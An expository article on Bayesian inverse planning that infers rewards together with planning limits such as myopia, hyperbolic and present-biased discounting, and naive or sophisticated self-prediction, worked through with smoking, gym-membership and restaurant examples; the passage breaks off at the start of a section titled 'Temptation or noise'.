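# Inferring rewards together with planning limits: Bayesian inverse planning with myopic, hyperbolic and noisy agents

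## The problem: one behaviour, many pairs of goal and planner

Bayesian inverse planning infers what an agent wants from what it does. The observer models how the agent plans, computes the probability of the observed actions under each possible goal, and uses Bayes' rule to turn those probabilities into a degree of belief in each goal. Early versions assumed that the agent plans well apart from random slips. Later versions infer the goal together with the agent's planning limits, such as a short lookahead or too much weight on the present. Psychologists, economists and machine learning researchers all use methods of this kind, and all face the difficulty that two agents with different goals and different ways of planning can act exactly alike.

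*Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, reports that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About half (53.3%) tried to within the year, and 8.8% succeeded. An observer who saw only the cigarettes would count thousands of choices to smoke and very few not to, and might conclude that these people prefer smoking to quitting, which two thirds of them would deny. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit to make the point that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

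In the "rational addiction" model that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, smokers weigh the pleasure of a cigarette against the future harm of a stronger addiction, and smoke because the pleasure is worth it. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, tested whether smokers look ahead, using cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet put into effect. Consumption fell before the taxes took effect, which rules out a model in which smokers consider only the present. The paper also presented a second model, in which smokers look ahead but give extra weight to the present, and so keep breaking their own plans. The two models' predictions were so similar that the data could not distinguish between them.

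The choice between the models still matters for policy. If smokers carry out their own plans, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm smoking does to others. If they do not, the tax should also cover the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi estimate would raise the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

### States, actions, rewards and the planner

A Markov decision process is the usual formal model of a sequence of choices. It consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function R assigns each state or action a number that represents how much the agent wants it.

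For example, a smoker chooses each evening whether to smoke or abstain. Smoking brings an immediate reward of 4, then a bad morning with a reward of −6. Abstaining brings 0 both in the evening and in the morning. Each time step is half a day.

The agent's policy is the probability with which it takes each action in each state. "Smokes on 73 evenings out of 100" describes a policy, and however long the observer watches, the policy is the most that watching can reveal. Behind it stands the planner, the procedure that turns a reward function and an environment into actions. One part of the planner is the discount function D(t), the weight that the agent gives to a reward t steps away, with D(0) = 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the weighted sum of rewards that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s:

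Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R now + D(1) × R one step later + D(2) × R two steps later + … ]

For the smoker, Q(abstain) = 0 and Q(smoke) = 4 − 6 × D(1), so the choice depends on D(1), the weight given to tomorrow morning. The table lists the forms of D(t) that matter most in this literature and the value of smoking under each. The last column gives the value of the same cigarette when the smoker considers it one evening earlier, with the pleasure two steps away and the bad morning three.

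| Discounting | D(t) | D(1) | Value of smoking tonight | Value of tomorrow's cigarette, seen tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Limited lookahead, depth n = 0 | 1 up to step n, then 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Exponential, γ = 1/2 | γ^t | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1 + kt) | 1/2 | 1 | −0.17 |
| Present bias, b = 1/2 and γ = 1 | 1 now, then b × γ^t | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |

A planner with a small n is called myopic. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stress in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that limited lookahead differs in kind from steep discounting. An exponential discount shrinks distant rewards but never removes them, while a limited lookahead cuts them off.

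The exponential, hyperbolic and present-biased smokers all value tonight's cigarette at 1, so we couldn't tell them apart by watching them, however many evenings we watched. But their plans for tomorrow differ. For the exponential smoker, each further step of delay multiplies both rewards by the same γ, so their relative size doesn't change and this smoker intends to smoke tomorrow too. The other two intend to abstain tomorrow but smoke when the evening comes, a reversal that formalises the wish to quit.

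Plans are therefore a second source of evidence. *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019) followed 397 American smokers for twelve weeks, measured in advance how much each would pay for a future reward for abstaining, and compared this with what they did when the week came. The participants overestimated their own abstinence by nearly 40 percentage points. Their estimated present bias b averaged 0.67, but on average they expected it to be 0.85, so they underestimated how biased they would be. Judged by their long-run preferences, smoking cost them about $400 a week. The estimate of b draws on the gap between plan and action, but the dollar figure also requires deciding that the long-run preferences are the ones that count, which no record of behaviour can settle.

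### From actions back to goals

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a good policy for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain an observed policy. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say a reward function is worth inferring mainly because it often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy does and can guide action in situations that the observations never covered. The largest published application they know of inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips.

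Many reward functions will usually fit the same actions. Early algorithms chose one of them by an added rule. The Bayesian approach keeps them all and gives each a probability. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a theory of how people understand each other, and wrote it as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

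where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the prior, the observer's belief in each goal before seeing anything. The factor before it is the likelihood, and computing it takes a planner: the observer supposes that the agent has a certain goal, works out what an agent with that goal would do, and reads off the probability of what the agent in fact did.

In their first experiment, sixteen people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and rated at several points which goal it was heading for. In some mazes, the wall in the dot's way had a gap. When the dot went around such a wall, people soon began to doubt that it was going to B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The model also assigned B a lower probability. The unused shortcut is evidence against B only if the observer assumes something about how the dot plans.

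Baker and colleagues also give an example of how much an inference depends on the explanations the observer allows. A woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and set off on her next errand. If the observer's model permits only one fixed goal, the observer can explain her turn only as random error, whatever she was really doing. In the first maze experiment, the version of the model that best matched people's judgments let the goal change along the way.

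Usage of the two names varies. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) reserves "inverse planning" for methods that model the agent's thinking as well as its reward. The 2009 maze models did so only slightly, because their agents knew the whole maze, planned the best route through it, and erred only through noise.

### Why random error is not enough

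The standard model of that noise is the Boltzmann, or softmax, rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × Q), where Q is the action's value and α is the precision of choice. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a large α it nearly always takes the action with the highest value. A smoker who values tonight's cigarette at 1 and abstaining at 0 smokes with probability 0.73 if α = 1 and 0.95 if α = 3.

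Under this rule, at any α above zero, the action with the highest Q is also the most probable one. Suppose an observer sees someone smoke on 73% of evenings, and assumes that the person gives the future its full weight and errs only at random. If a bad morning is worth −6, the value of smoking is −2, and the probability of smoking is one half at α = 0 and lower at every higher α, so no α produces 73%. The observer has to change the reward, for instance by deciding that the bad morning is worth only −3. The assumption about errors forces the observer to conclude, whatever the data, that the person most values the action they choose most often.

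More observations make this worse. Random errors average out over many evenings, but a bias pushes the same way every time, so the observer grows more certain of the wrong reward. Evans and colleagues argue that people's departures from good planning are mostly systematic, including when they hold on to false beliefs, plan badly and give in to temptation. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) raise the same concern about AI systems in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. An analyst who assumes that a language model maximises perfectly will mistake its reasoning errors for preferences.

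### Inferring both at once

The remedy is to place the planner among the unknowns. The observer sets a prior over pairs of reward and planner and computes the joint posterior:

P(R, planner | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, planner) × P(R, planner)

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its reward function, its beliefs about the world, the discount parameter k, the noise parameter α, and a type, and they infer all of these together. The type specifies whether the agent discounts and, if so, whether it foresees its own changes of mind.

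The smoking example illustrates such a posterior. Suppose the bad morning is worth either −3 or −6, its weight D(1) is either 1 or 1/2, and each of the four pairs has a prior probability of 25%. Suppose also that the observer knows α = 1 and the evening reward is 4. The observer then sees the person smoke on seven of ten evenings.

| Bad morning | D(1) | Value of smoking | Probability of smoking | Posterior after ten evenings |
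|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 47% |
| −6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.73 | 47% |
| −3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 5% |
| −6 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | under 0.01% |

Observing ten evenings is enough to nearly rule out a person who minds the morning a lot and gives it full weight. But even ten thousand evenings would not help distinguish someone who minds it a little and gives it full weight from someone who minds it twice as much and gives it half weight. Both pairs give every possible record of evenings the same probability, so an observer who started with odds of nine to one in favour of full weight would still have those odds at the end.

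A parameter is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible value. In this example, the product of the harm and its weight is identified, but neither is identified separately. If α is also unknown, the product is not identified either, since doubling every reward and halving α leaves the policy unchanged. More generally, many pairs of reward and planner can generate the same behaviour, so inferring the reward requires an assumption about how the person plans. Kim and colleagues state this general point, which theorists have proved in several forms since 2018.

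Inferring preferences and planning limits together can still improve predictions. Abels and colleagues had language models play three games that set private gain against the common good. They estimated the models' preferences along with a discount factor, the chance of looking only one step ahead, the precision of choice, a tendency to repeat the last action and a rate of random lapses. This predicted unseen choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning. The result is good evidence that the planning limits belong in the model, but weaker evidence that the model separates preferences from planning correctly, because two pairs of preferences and planner that imply the same policy predict equally well.

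### The same mathematics in economics

Economists reached nearly the same equations in the 1980s, under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust set out the correspondence. An agent who always takes the best action should never vary its choice in the same state, but real people do. The economists explain this by saying that the person sees something the observer does not. Each evening every option carries an extra reward, a "preference shock", that only the smoker knows about, perhaps because a friend offers a cigarette or rain has made the balcony wet. With these rewards included, the smoker picks the better option every time.

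If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, then to the observer the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), which is the Boltzmann rule with α = 1/σ. The formula for a single choice is therefore the same whether an evening without a cigarette was a slip or a sensible response to the rain.

Over longer sequences, the readings can assign different values to a later choice. An agent who expects useful shocks gains from having that choice, and the economists' formula includes the gain. When the options are worth 1 and 0 and α = 1, the choice between them is worth log(e + 1), or about 1.31, while the best option alone is worth 1. The first Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published in 2007, used the value of the best option alone and so treated the variation as error.

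The meaning of β varies between these fields. It stands for α in Baker and colleagues, b in Chaloupka and colleagues, and γ in Rawat and Rust.

Preference shocks explain why choices vary around the best plan, but they do not remove the assumption of a best plan, so they do not solve the smoker's problem. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that neither field has done much to infer the rewards of people who plan imperfectly, or to find out whether people choose poorly because they cannot optimise or because their beliefs are mistaken.

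## Writing down the planner: noise, lookahead, discounting and false beliefs

To infer how someone plans, an observer must first write each candidate way of planning as a procedure that assigns a probability to every action. The planners in this literature are short programs, and some differ by a single symbol.

### Choosing and valuing

The basic planner consists of two functions that call each other. The first chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule:

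P(a | s) ∝ exp(α × Q(s, a))

The second values an action by adding the reward it brings now to the value of whatever the agent does next:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + average of Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, which the environment determines, perhaps at random, and a′ is the next action, which comes from the choosing function. To value an action, the planner has to simulate its next choice, which requires valuing the actions available then. This recursion stops when the episode ends or time runs out.

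Evaluating every sequence of actions separately is slow. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues (2016–2019), uses the example of an agent on a line of integers that can step left, step right or stay. Ten steps allow 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of actions. Many sequences pass through the same positions, so a program that stores and reuses each result needs only a table with at most 21 positions for each number of steps remaining.

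Randomness in the world (s′) affects plans differently from randomness in the agent's choices (a′). The textbook describes a hiker whose shortest path to a peak runs along the edge of a steep hill. She takes it on firm ground, but goes the long way round if mud gives her a 10% chance of slipping sideways at each step. Choice noise has much less influence on her route, because under the Boltzmann rule the probability of an error falls exponentially with the expected utility it loses. At α = 1, an action that is worse than the only alternative by 1 has a probability of 27%, and one that is worse by 10 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Because this planner makes small errors often but large ones rarely, it is an odd model of someone who makes the same serious mistake every day.

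### A counter for delay

Evans and colleagues add discounting by giving both functions another argument, a delay d, which is the number of steps between the present and the moment the planner is thinking about.

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(α × Q(s, a, d))

Q(s, a, d) = D(d) × R(s, a) + average of Q(s′, a′, d + 1)

For a hyperbolic discounter, D(d) = 1/(1 + kd). Whenever the agent really acts, d is 0. But the program also has to supply the imagined next action a′, and the choosing function now needs to know at what delay to make that choice. There are two natural answers:

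- Naive: a′ comes from P(a′ | s′, d + 1).
- Sophisticated: a′ comes from P(a′ | s′, 0).

The naive planner assumes that it will choose tomorrow using today's weights, which treat everything that happens tomorrow as delayed. The sophisticated planner resets the counter to 0 when it predicts tomorrow's choice, because that choice will be made in the present. Both value the results with today's weights, since the second equation still uses d + 1. A sophisticated planner can therefore foresee a choice that it would now regret and avoid the situation, even though it can't change what it will want later.

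*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines a third type, the resolute planner, which carries out the plan it made at the start. In the notation above, it is a naive planner that never resets its counter, so it makes its third real choice at d = 2. Its action in a given state therefore depends on when it arrives. Suppose D(t) = 1/(1 + t) and the choice is between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. If the offer comes at the start, the resolute planner takes the 2, because 2 is more than 3/2. If the offer comes two steps later, it waits for the 3, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. The resolute planner is the only one of the three that keeps to the preferences it had at the start, but an observer who recorded states and actions without the time would think it inconsistent.

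### The gym problem

Skalse and Abate use a small example in which the three types behave differently. A person at the front desk of a gym can buy a membership, with a reward of −1, or go home, with a reward of 0. A member can then exercise, with a reward of −16, or go home, with a reward of 0. A member who exercises then enjoys the benefits, with a reward of 30. With D(t) = 1/(1 + t), the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

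Seen from the desk, the possible plans are worth:

- buy, exercise and enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1
- buy, then go home: −1
- go home at once: 0

The best plan is to buy and exercise. But inside the gym, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

The resolute planner buys and exercises, because it still uses the weights it had at the desk, under which exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2. The naive planner buys, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. The sophisticated planner predicts at the desk that it would go home from the gym, so buying would bring only a loss of 1, and it doesn't buy.

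With a lookahead of n = 1, a person at the desk counts the exercise but not its benefit, so buying and exercising appears to be worth −17. Going home after buying would be better, but that still makes buying worth −1, so the person leaves without buying. With n = 2, the person also counts the benefit, and the whole plan is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13.

| Planner | Value of buying | At the desk | Value of exercising, once a member | Inside the gym |
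|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute, hyperbolic | 1 | Buys | 2 | Exercises |
| Naive, hyperbolic | 1 | Buys | −1 | Goes home |
| Sophisticated, hyperbolic | −1 | Goes home | −1 | Would go home |
| Lookahead n = 1 | −1 | Goes home | 14 | Would exercise |
| Lookahead n = 2 | 13 | Buys | 14 | Exercises |

An observer at the desk sees only three patterns of behavior from these five planners. The resolute planner behaves like the one with n = 2, and the sophisticated planner behaves like the one with n = 1. Only the naive planner buys a membership and doesn't use it. If someone gave the sophisticated and n = 1 planners a membership, only the n = 1 planner would use it.

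At the desk, the sophisticated planner would also accept a contract that forced it to exercise, even with an extra immediate penalty of anything below 1, because the contract would raise the value of its plan from 0 to 1. The naive planner sees no need for such a contract.

### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

The reversal inside the gym comes from the shape of D(t). Suppose an effort x at delay t brings a benefit y one step later. The effort is worthwhile if y × D(t + 1) > x × D(t), or equivalently D(t + 1)/D(t) > x/y. As the moment approaches, t falls, so the agent can be sure never to change its mind, whatever x and y are, only if this ratio is the same at every t. Each further step of delay then multiplies the weight by the same number γ, so D(t) = γ^t. Robert Strotz published a proof in 1955 that no other form of discounting is consistent over time.

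The hyperbolic discounter in the gym weights the next step 1/2 as much as the present, but weights the step after that 2/3 as much as the next step. The cost of exercising divided by its benefit is 16/30, or about 0.53, which lies between these two ratios, so the person's preference changes between the desk and the gym. If exercise cost 14, they would prefer to exercise in both places, and if it cost 21, they would prefer not to in either.

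An exponential discounter would buy the membership and then go home only by mistake. Exercising is worthwhile inside the gym if γ is above 0.53, and buying is worthwhile at the desk if γ is above 0.59, so anyone patient enough to buy is also patient enough to exercise. An observer who considers only exponential discounting would have to attribute an unused membership to noise or to something the person learned after buying it.

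Limited lookahead also produces reversals, but in the opposite direction. The ratio is 1 inside the window and drops to 0 at its edge, so a person can find a task pointless when it is far off and worthwhile when it is near. Reversals don't occur when n = 0, which is the same as γ = 0, or when n covers the whole episode, which is the same as γ = 1.

Under exponential discounting, an agent ranks the remaining plans the same way later as it does now. The naive planner therefore predicts its later choices correctly, and the sophisticated planner has no change of preference to anticipate. Skalse and Abate prove that, without noise, the naive, sophisticated and resolute planners all reduce to ordinary optimal planning in this case, so no amount of behaviour could show an observer whether such a planner is naive.

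### When sophistication leaves the action open

The definition of a sophisticated planner doesn't always determine what the planner will do, a complication that naive planning lacks. Skalse and Abate give the example of a crossroads where turning right brings a reward of 1/2 at once, while turning left leads to a second choice, between 1 at once and 2 one step later. With D(t) = 1/(1 + t), both options will be worth 1 when the second choice comes, so the later self may take either. From the crossroads, however, they are worth 1/2 and 2/3. If the later self would take the 2, turning left is clearly better. If it would take the 1, both turns are worth 1/2 and the planner may go either way. Both versions of the planner satisfy the definition, so Skalse and Abate add the assumption that it breaks ties evenly.

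In problems with no fixed end, a sophisticated planner may have to act at random even though it makes no errors. In another of their examples, the agent can take a reward of 1 and almost certainly return to the same choice, or start on a long path to a reward of 100. If it expects to start next time, taking the small reward once more is worth about 4.1, while starting now is worth 3.3, so it should wait. If it expects never to start, taking small rewards forever is worth only about 3.0, so it should start now. Whichever action it expects to take in future, it prefers the other one now, so the only sophisticated policies mix the two. An observer could easily mistake this mixing for choice noise.

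### Between naive and sophisticated

The counter works the same way for present bias, where D(d) is 1 at d = 0 and b × γ^d after that. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces this formula to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak (1968) and to David Laibson (1997). Its practical advantage over the hyperbola is that it has separate parameters for present bias (b) and ordinary impatience (γ), instead of a single k.

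Present bias also makes it easy to write down a partially naive planner, which knows that it will be tempted but underestimates how much. The program resets the counter to 0 for imagined choices, as it does for a sophisticated planner, but makes those choices with an expected bias b̂ instead of the true b. The planner is sophisticated if b̂ = b and naive if b̂ = 1. The smokers that Chaloupka and colleagues studied were, on average, between the two.

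In the gym problem with γ = 1, a member exercises if 30b is more than 16, or b is above about 0.53. Someone with b = 0.5 therefore goes home instead of exercising. They still buy a membership if their b̂ is above 0.53, because they expect to exercise and value the plan at −1 + 0.5 × 14 = 6. Otherwise they stay away. From this choice we can learn only whether b̂ is above or below 0.53, so telling b̂ = 0.6 from b̂ = 1 would take a gym with different prices.

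### Cutting off the future

The program can code limited lookahead with the existing counter by setting D(d) to 1 for d up to n and 0 beyond. The textbook calls this agent "Reward-myopic" and gives its limit as n + 1, the number of steps whose rewards it counts. *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), an earlier workshop paper by Evans and two co-authors, also covers limited planners.

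The window moves with the agent, so a planner that considers rewards up to step 5 when it takes its first action considers rewards up to step 6 when it takes its second. Like the naive hyperbolic discounter, it doesn't allow for this. It imagines its next choice at d + 1, as if it would still ignore rewards after step 5 when it makes that choice.

That mistake also means the planner needs less computation, because the program can stop as soon as d passes n. A sophisticated version would have to continue to the end of the episode. To predict its next choice, it would need to know what its next self will see, which includes a step beyond its own window. To predict that self's expectations, it would need the step after that, and so on. If limited lookahead stands for a limit on mental effort, it makes sense to assume the naive version.

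A short window fails in the textbook's example of a mountain climb, which gets more exhausting and painful until the summit. It does surprisingly well in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to discover. Even an agent with n = 0, who considers only the immediate reward, tends to end up with good options, provided its choices are noisy. The noise leads it to explore options that look worse, which it would otherwise never try.

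### False beliefs

All the planners so far know what state they are in. To relax this, Evans and colleagues replace the known state with a distribution p(s), the probability that the agent gives to each possible state. After an observation o, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × P(o | s)

The planner then averages Q over the states it considers possible, while the environment responds according to the true state. A belief is false when p gives the true state little or no probability. For example, an agent that plans perfectly may still walk to a closed shop because it believes the shop is open.

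Beliefs can produce the same behavior as the biases. Suppose someone gives every reward in the gym problem its full weight but thinks exercise has only a 50% chance of doing them any good, so they expect a reward of 15 from it instead of 30. Exercising is then worth −1 in total, and they go home from the desk, as the sophisticated planner does.

Suppose next that new members take a fitness test before they decide whether to exercise. The result is promising with probability 0.6 if exercise would help the person and 0.2 if it wouldn't. A promising result raises the chance that exercise will help to 0.75, which makes exercising worth 6.5. A poor result lowers the chance to 1/3, and the person goes home. Since 40% of results are promising, buying a membership is worth −1 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 1.6. The person therefore buys one, and in 60% of cases leaves without exercising, as the naive planner does.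 An observer who didn't know about the test couldn't tell this careful planner from a naive one.

But explaining a change in behavior by a false belief requires something that changes the belief at the right moment. The textbook describes a smoker, Fred, who knows the health effects, has tried to quit several times and still wants to. To explain each relapse this way, we would have to find an observation that persuaded him that smoking was good for him after all, and that he disregarded after the cigarette. His cravings are not such an observation, because they change what he wants without giving him any information about the world.

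### Ignoring what one will learn

An agent with uncertain beliefs can also be short-sighted about learning. The textbook's "Update-myopic" agent counts all future rewards but assumes it will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. When the program simulates the agent's choices beyond that point, the simulated agent still tracks the effects of its actions but no longer updates its beliefs from observations.

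In one of the textbook's examples, someone is looking for dinner in a foreign city. They know one restaurant of quality 3. Some blocks away are two others, of quality 5 and quality 0, but they don't know which is which. Anyone who walks up to a restaurant can see how busy it is. If the walk takes little effort, a full planner goes to the pair, looks inside and expects to eat at the better one. The update-myopic planner assumes that it still won't be able to tell them apart when it gets there, so it values either of them at 2.5 and prefers the one it knows, or perhaps inspects another restaurant close by. It would in fact look inside on arrival, so its model of its later self is wrong, though it may have no time preference.

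Some evidence suggests that people plan this way. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* (2013) compared several models of people's choices in a bandit task, and the best fit was a partly myopic rule of this kind combined with a fading memory.

### Planning by sampling

A planner can also save effort by simulating only a few futures. A Monte Carlo planner replaces the exact average in the formula for Q with the average reward over N simulated futures for each action, then takes the action with the highest average. Its choices vary because the simulated futures are random. Suppose exercising gives a reward of −16, plus 30 with probability 0.6. Its average value is 2, so a full planner always exercises. A planner that simulates one future exercises 60% of the time. With three futures, it exercises if at least two include the reward of 30, which happens 65% of the time. This percentage approaches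 100% as N grows.

A sampling planner can be more likely to choose the worse action than the better one, which is impossible under the Boltzmann rule. Suppose that an action brings 5 for certain but also carries a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so that it is worth −5 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the planner imagines ten futures, about 90% of the time none of them includes the loss, and the planner takes the risk. An observer who assumed Boltzmann noise would conclude that this person likes danger.

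Sampling can even produce something that looks like discounting. Suppose an agent cares about distant rewards as much as immediate ones, but its simulations get less reliable with distance, so their error has variance w × t at delay t. If true rewards vary around 0 with variance v, the best estimate of a future reward is the simulated reward times v/(v + wt). This factor equals 1/(1 + kt) with k = w/v, which is the hyperbolic discount function. On average, the agent therefore weights distant rewards as a hyperbolic discounter would.

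### Noise in imagined choices

The Boltzmann rule describes the agent's real choices, but the modeler must also decide whether the choices the agent imagines are noisy, and it is easy to make this decision by accident. In Evans and colleagues' recursion, the imagined choices are noisy because the same function produces both kinds. Skalse and Abate apply noise only to the present choice, so their planner imagines later choices without noise.

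The two conventions assign different values to a later choice. For a choice between options worth 1 and 0, with α = 1, a planner that expects no slips assigns a value of 1. Evans and colleagues' planner expects to pick the better option 73% of the time, so it assigns 0.73. The economists' formula gave 1.31 for the same choice. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms differ in a similar way. The textbook notes that value estimates in Q-learning leave out the effect of the agent's future exploration, while those in SARSA include it.

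In the gym problem with hyperbolic discounting and α = 1, the convention changes the probability of buying a membership:

| Planner | Expects no slips | Expects slips |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 73% | 68% |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 39% |

Expecting slips makes the naive planner a little less confident that it will exercise. The sophisticated planner now expects a 27% chance of exercising by mistake, which it would welcome when it is at the desk, so buying looks less bad. The two types' chances of buying are therefore closer, and a purchase is weaker evidence of naivety.

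Including noise in imagined choices also solves the crossroads problem, because the Boltzmann rule splits a tie evenly without any further assumption. But naive and sophisticated planners then no longer coincide under exponential discounting. Evans and colleagues' naive planner imagines its next choice at d + 1, where discounting has shrunk every value and so made the choice more random under the Boltzmann rule. With γ = 1/2 and α = 1, an agent who will really choose 2 over 0 with probability 0.88 expects, one step ahead, to do so with probability 0.73. The sophisticated planner resets d and expects 0.88. An exponential discounter's behaviour could then seem to show whether it is naive, although the two planners differ only in how much noise the program puts into their imagined choices.

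## Computing the joint posterior: the restaurant experiments

Once each planner is written as a program, an observer can run it with many different parameters and see which runs produce the agent's actions. Evans and colleagues did this for people looking for somewhere to eat, using examples small enough to check by hand.

### A grid of possible agents

Of the five unknowns (beliefs, reward function, type, k and α), only the type has a short list of possible values: no discounting, naive or sophisticated. The others can vary continuously, so Evans and colleagues chose a limited set of values for each, which together form a grid. For every point on the grid, the program takes three steps:

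1. It solves the planning problem for an agent with those parameters.
2. It finds the probability of each action that the real agent took, and multiplies these probabilities together.
3. It multiplies the result by the prior probability of those parameters.

Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the joint posterior. Evans and colleagues wrote the program in WebPPL, a language in which the programmer describes how the data could have been generated and the software infers the posterior. Because the program evaluates every grid point instead of a sample, its answer is exact for the grid, but the grid is still an approximation.

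The grid's size is the product of the numbers of values for each parameter, so it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The restaurant examples have three kinds of restaurant, each with one reward on arrival and another a step later, which makes six rewards. With five values for each, there are 15,625 possible reward functions. Adding five values of α for every type of agent, and five of k for the two types that discount, brings the total to 859,375 agents. If the observer is also unsure how strongly the agent believes that a certain shop is open, five values for that belief raise the total to 4.3 million.

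Each of these agents also needs its own plan. Reusing stored results saves work within one plan, but changing k or a reward changes the values, so the program has to start again. Beliefs make each plan larger. If the agent hasn't yet seen whether a shop is open, the planner needs separate values for "not seen", "seen open" and "seen closed", so four such shops give 81 combinations for every position on the map. Full enumeration therefore suits small examples, and larger problems need faster methods.

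For the prior, Evans and colleagues used independent uniform distributions on bounded intervals. Because the priors are independent, any link between k and the rewards in the posterior comes from the agent's actions. Values outside the bounds have zero posterior probability, however strong the evidence for them. A uniform prior is also not fully neutral, because it depends on the scale used for the parameter. A uniform prior on α from 0 to 1,000 gives a probability of only 0.1% to values below 1, where choices are very noisy. An example in the online textbook instead uses the values 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and gives the lowest two a combined probability of 30%.

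### Alice and Beth

In the restaurant examples, the main street leads from the starting point past a donut shop, D2, to a vegetarian cafe. D1, another shop in the same donut chain, is slightly closer to the start, in a different direction. A side street leaves the main street before D2, passes a noodle shop and reaches the cafe by a longer route. On the textbook's version of the map, D1 is 4 steps from the start, D2 is 5, and the cafe is 7 by the main street or 9 by the side street.

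Alice sets off along the main street towards the cafe, but turns into D2 and eats there. Beth takes the side street and eats at the cafe. If both donut branches are equally good, perfect planning can't explain Alice's route. A perfect planner who wanted donuts would have gone to D1, which was closer, and one who wanted the cafe would have kept walking.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain both walks. Suppose donuts are worth 3, the cafe is worth 6.6 and k = 2, so D(t) = 1/(1 + 2t). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that each restaurant gives a single reward on arrival, walking costs nothing and there is no choice noise.

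| Position | Nearest donuts | Cafe by main street | Cafe by side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Corner of the side street | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Outside D2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | – |

A naive planner prefers to take the main street to the cafe until it reaches D2, where it values the donuts more, and this produces Alice's walk. A sophisticated planner knows that it would stop for donuts on the main street, so it compares only the donuts and the side street. The side street is slightly better both at the start and at the corner, which produces Beth's walk. Alice and Beth can therefore have the same rewards and the same k, and differ only in whether they foresee their own change of mind.

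The second reward, received one step after arrival, lets the paper's examples represent food that is pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards. Such food is especially tempting when the agent is nearby.

### What the walks imply about rewards

The observer has to infer the parameters from the walk. If donuts are worth 3, k = 2 and Alice is naive, the cafe must be worth more than 5, or she would have gone straight to D1. It must also be worth less than 7, or she would have walked past D2. Evans and colleagues computed the posterior over both rewards, on a scale from 0 to 10, and also found that Alice slightly prefers the cafe to the donuts.

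The range depends on k. At k = 0.5, the cafe must be worth between 4.5 and 5. Below k = 0.2, no reward fits, because discounting is too weak to change Alice's mind on the way.

Fewer combinations of reward and k explain Beth's walk. At k = 2, the cafe must be worth between 6.4 and 7. At k = 1.5, the range is 6.3 to 6.6, and at k = 1 or below no reward produces the detour. A higher reward for the cafe therefore requires stronger discounting. Evans and colleagues found the same relationship. If the cafe's reward is low, no value of k explains the data well, because Beth would have gone to the nearest donuts. If the reward is very high compared with k, she could have walked past D2 without giving in.

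Beliefs and rewards are also dependent in the posterior. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know this. She could have taken the side street because she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and continued to the cafe. Her walk is most probable when she values noodles highly if she was confident that the shop was open, but it gives no evidence about how much she likes noodles if she thought the shop was closed. In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans notes that false beliefs and poor plans make preferences harder to infer, even when they are only possibilities.

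Averages for each parameter would hide these links. Alice's walk is consistent with donuts worth 1 and a cafe worth 2, or donuts worth 4 and a cafe worth 8, but not with donuts worth 1 and a cafe worth 8. Reporting only a range for each reward would appear to allow all three combinations.

### Temptation or noise

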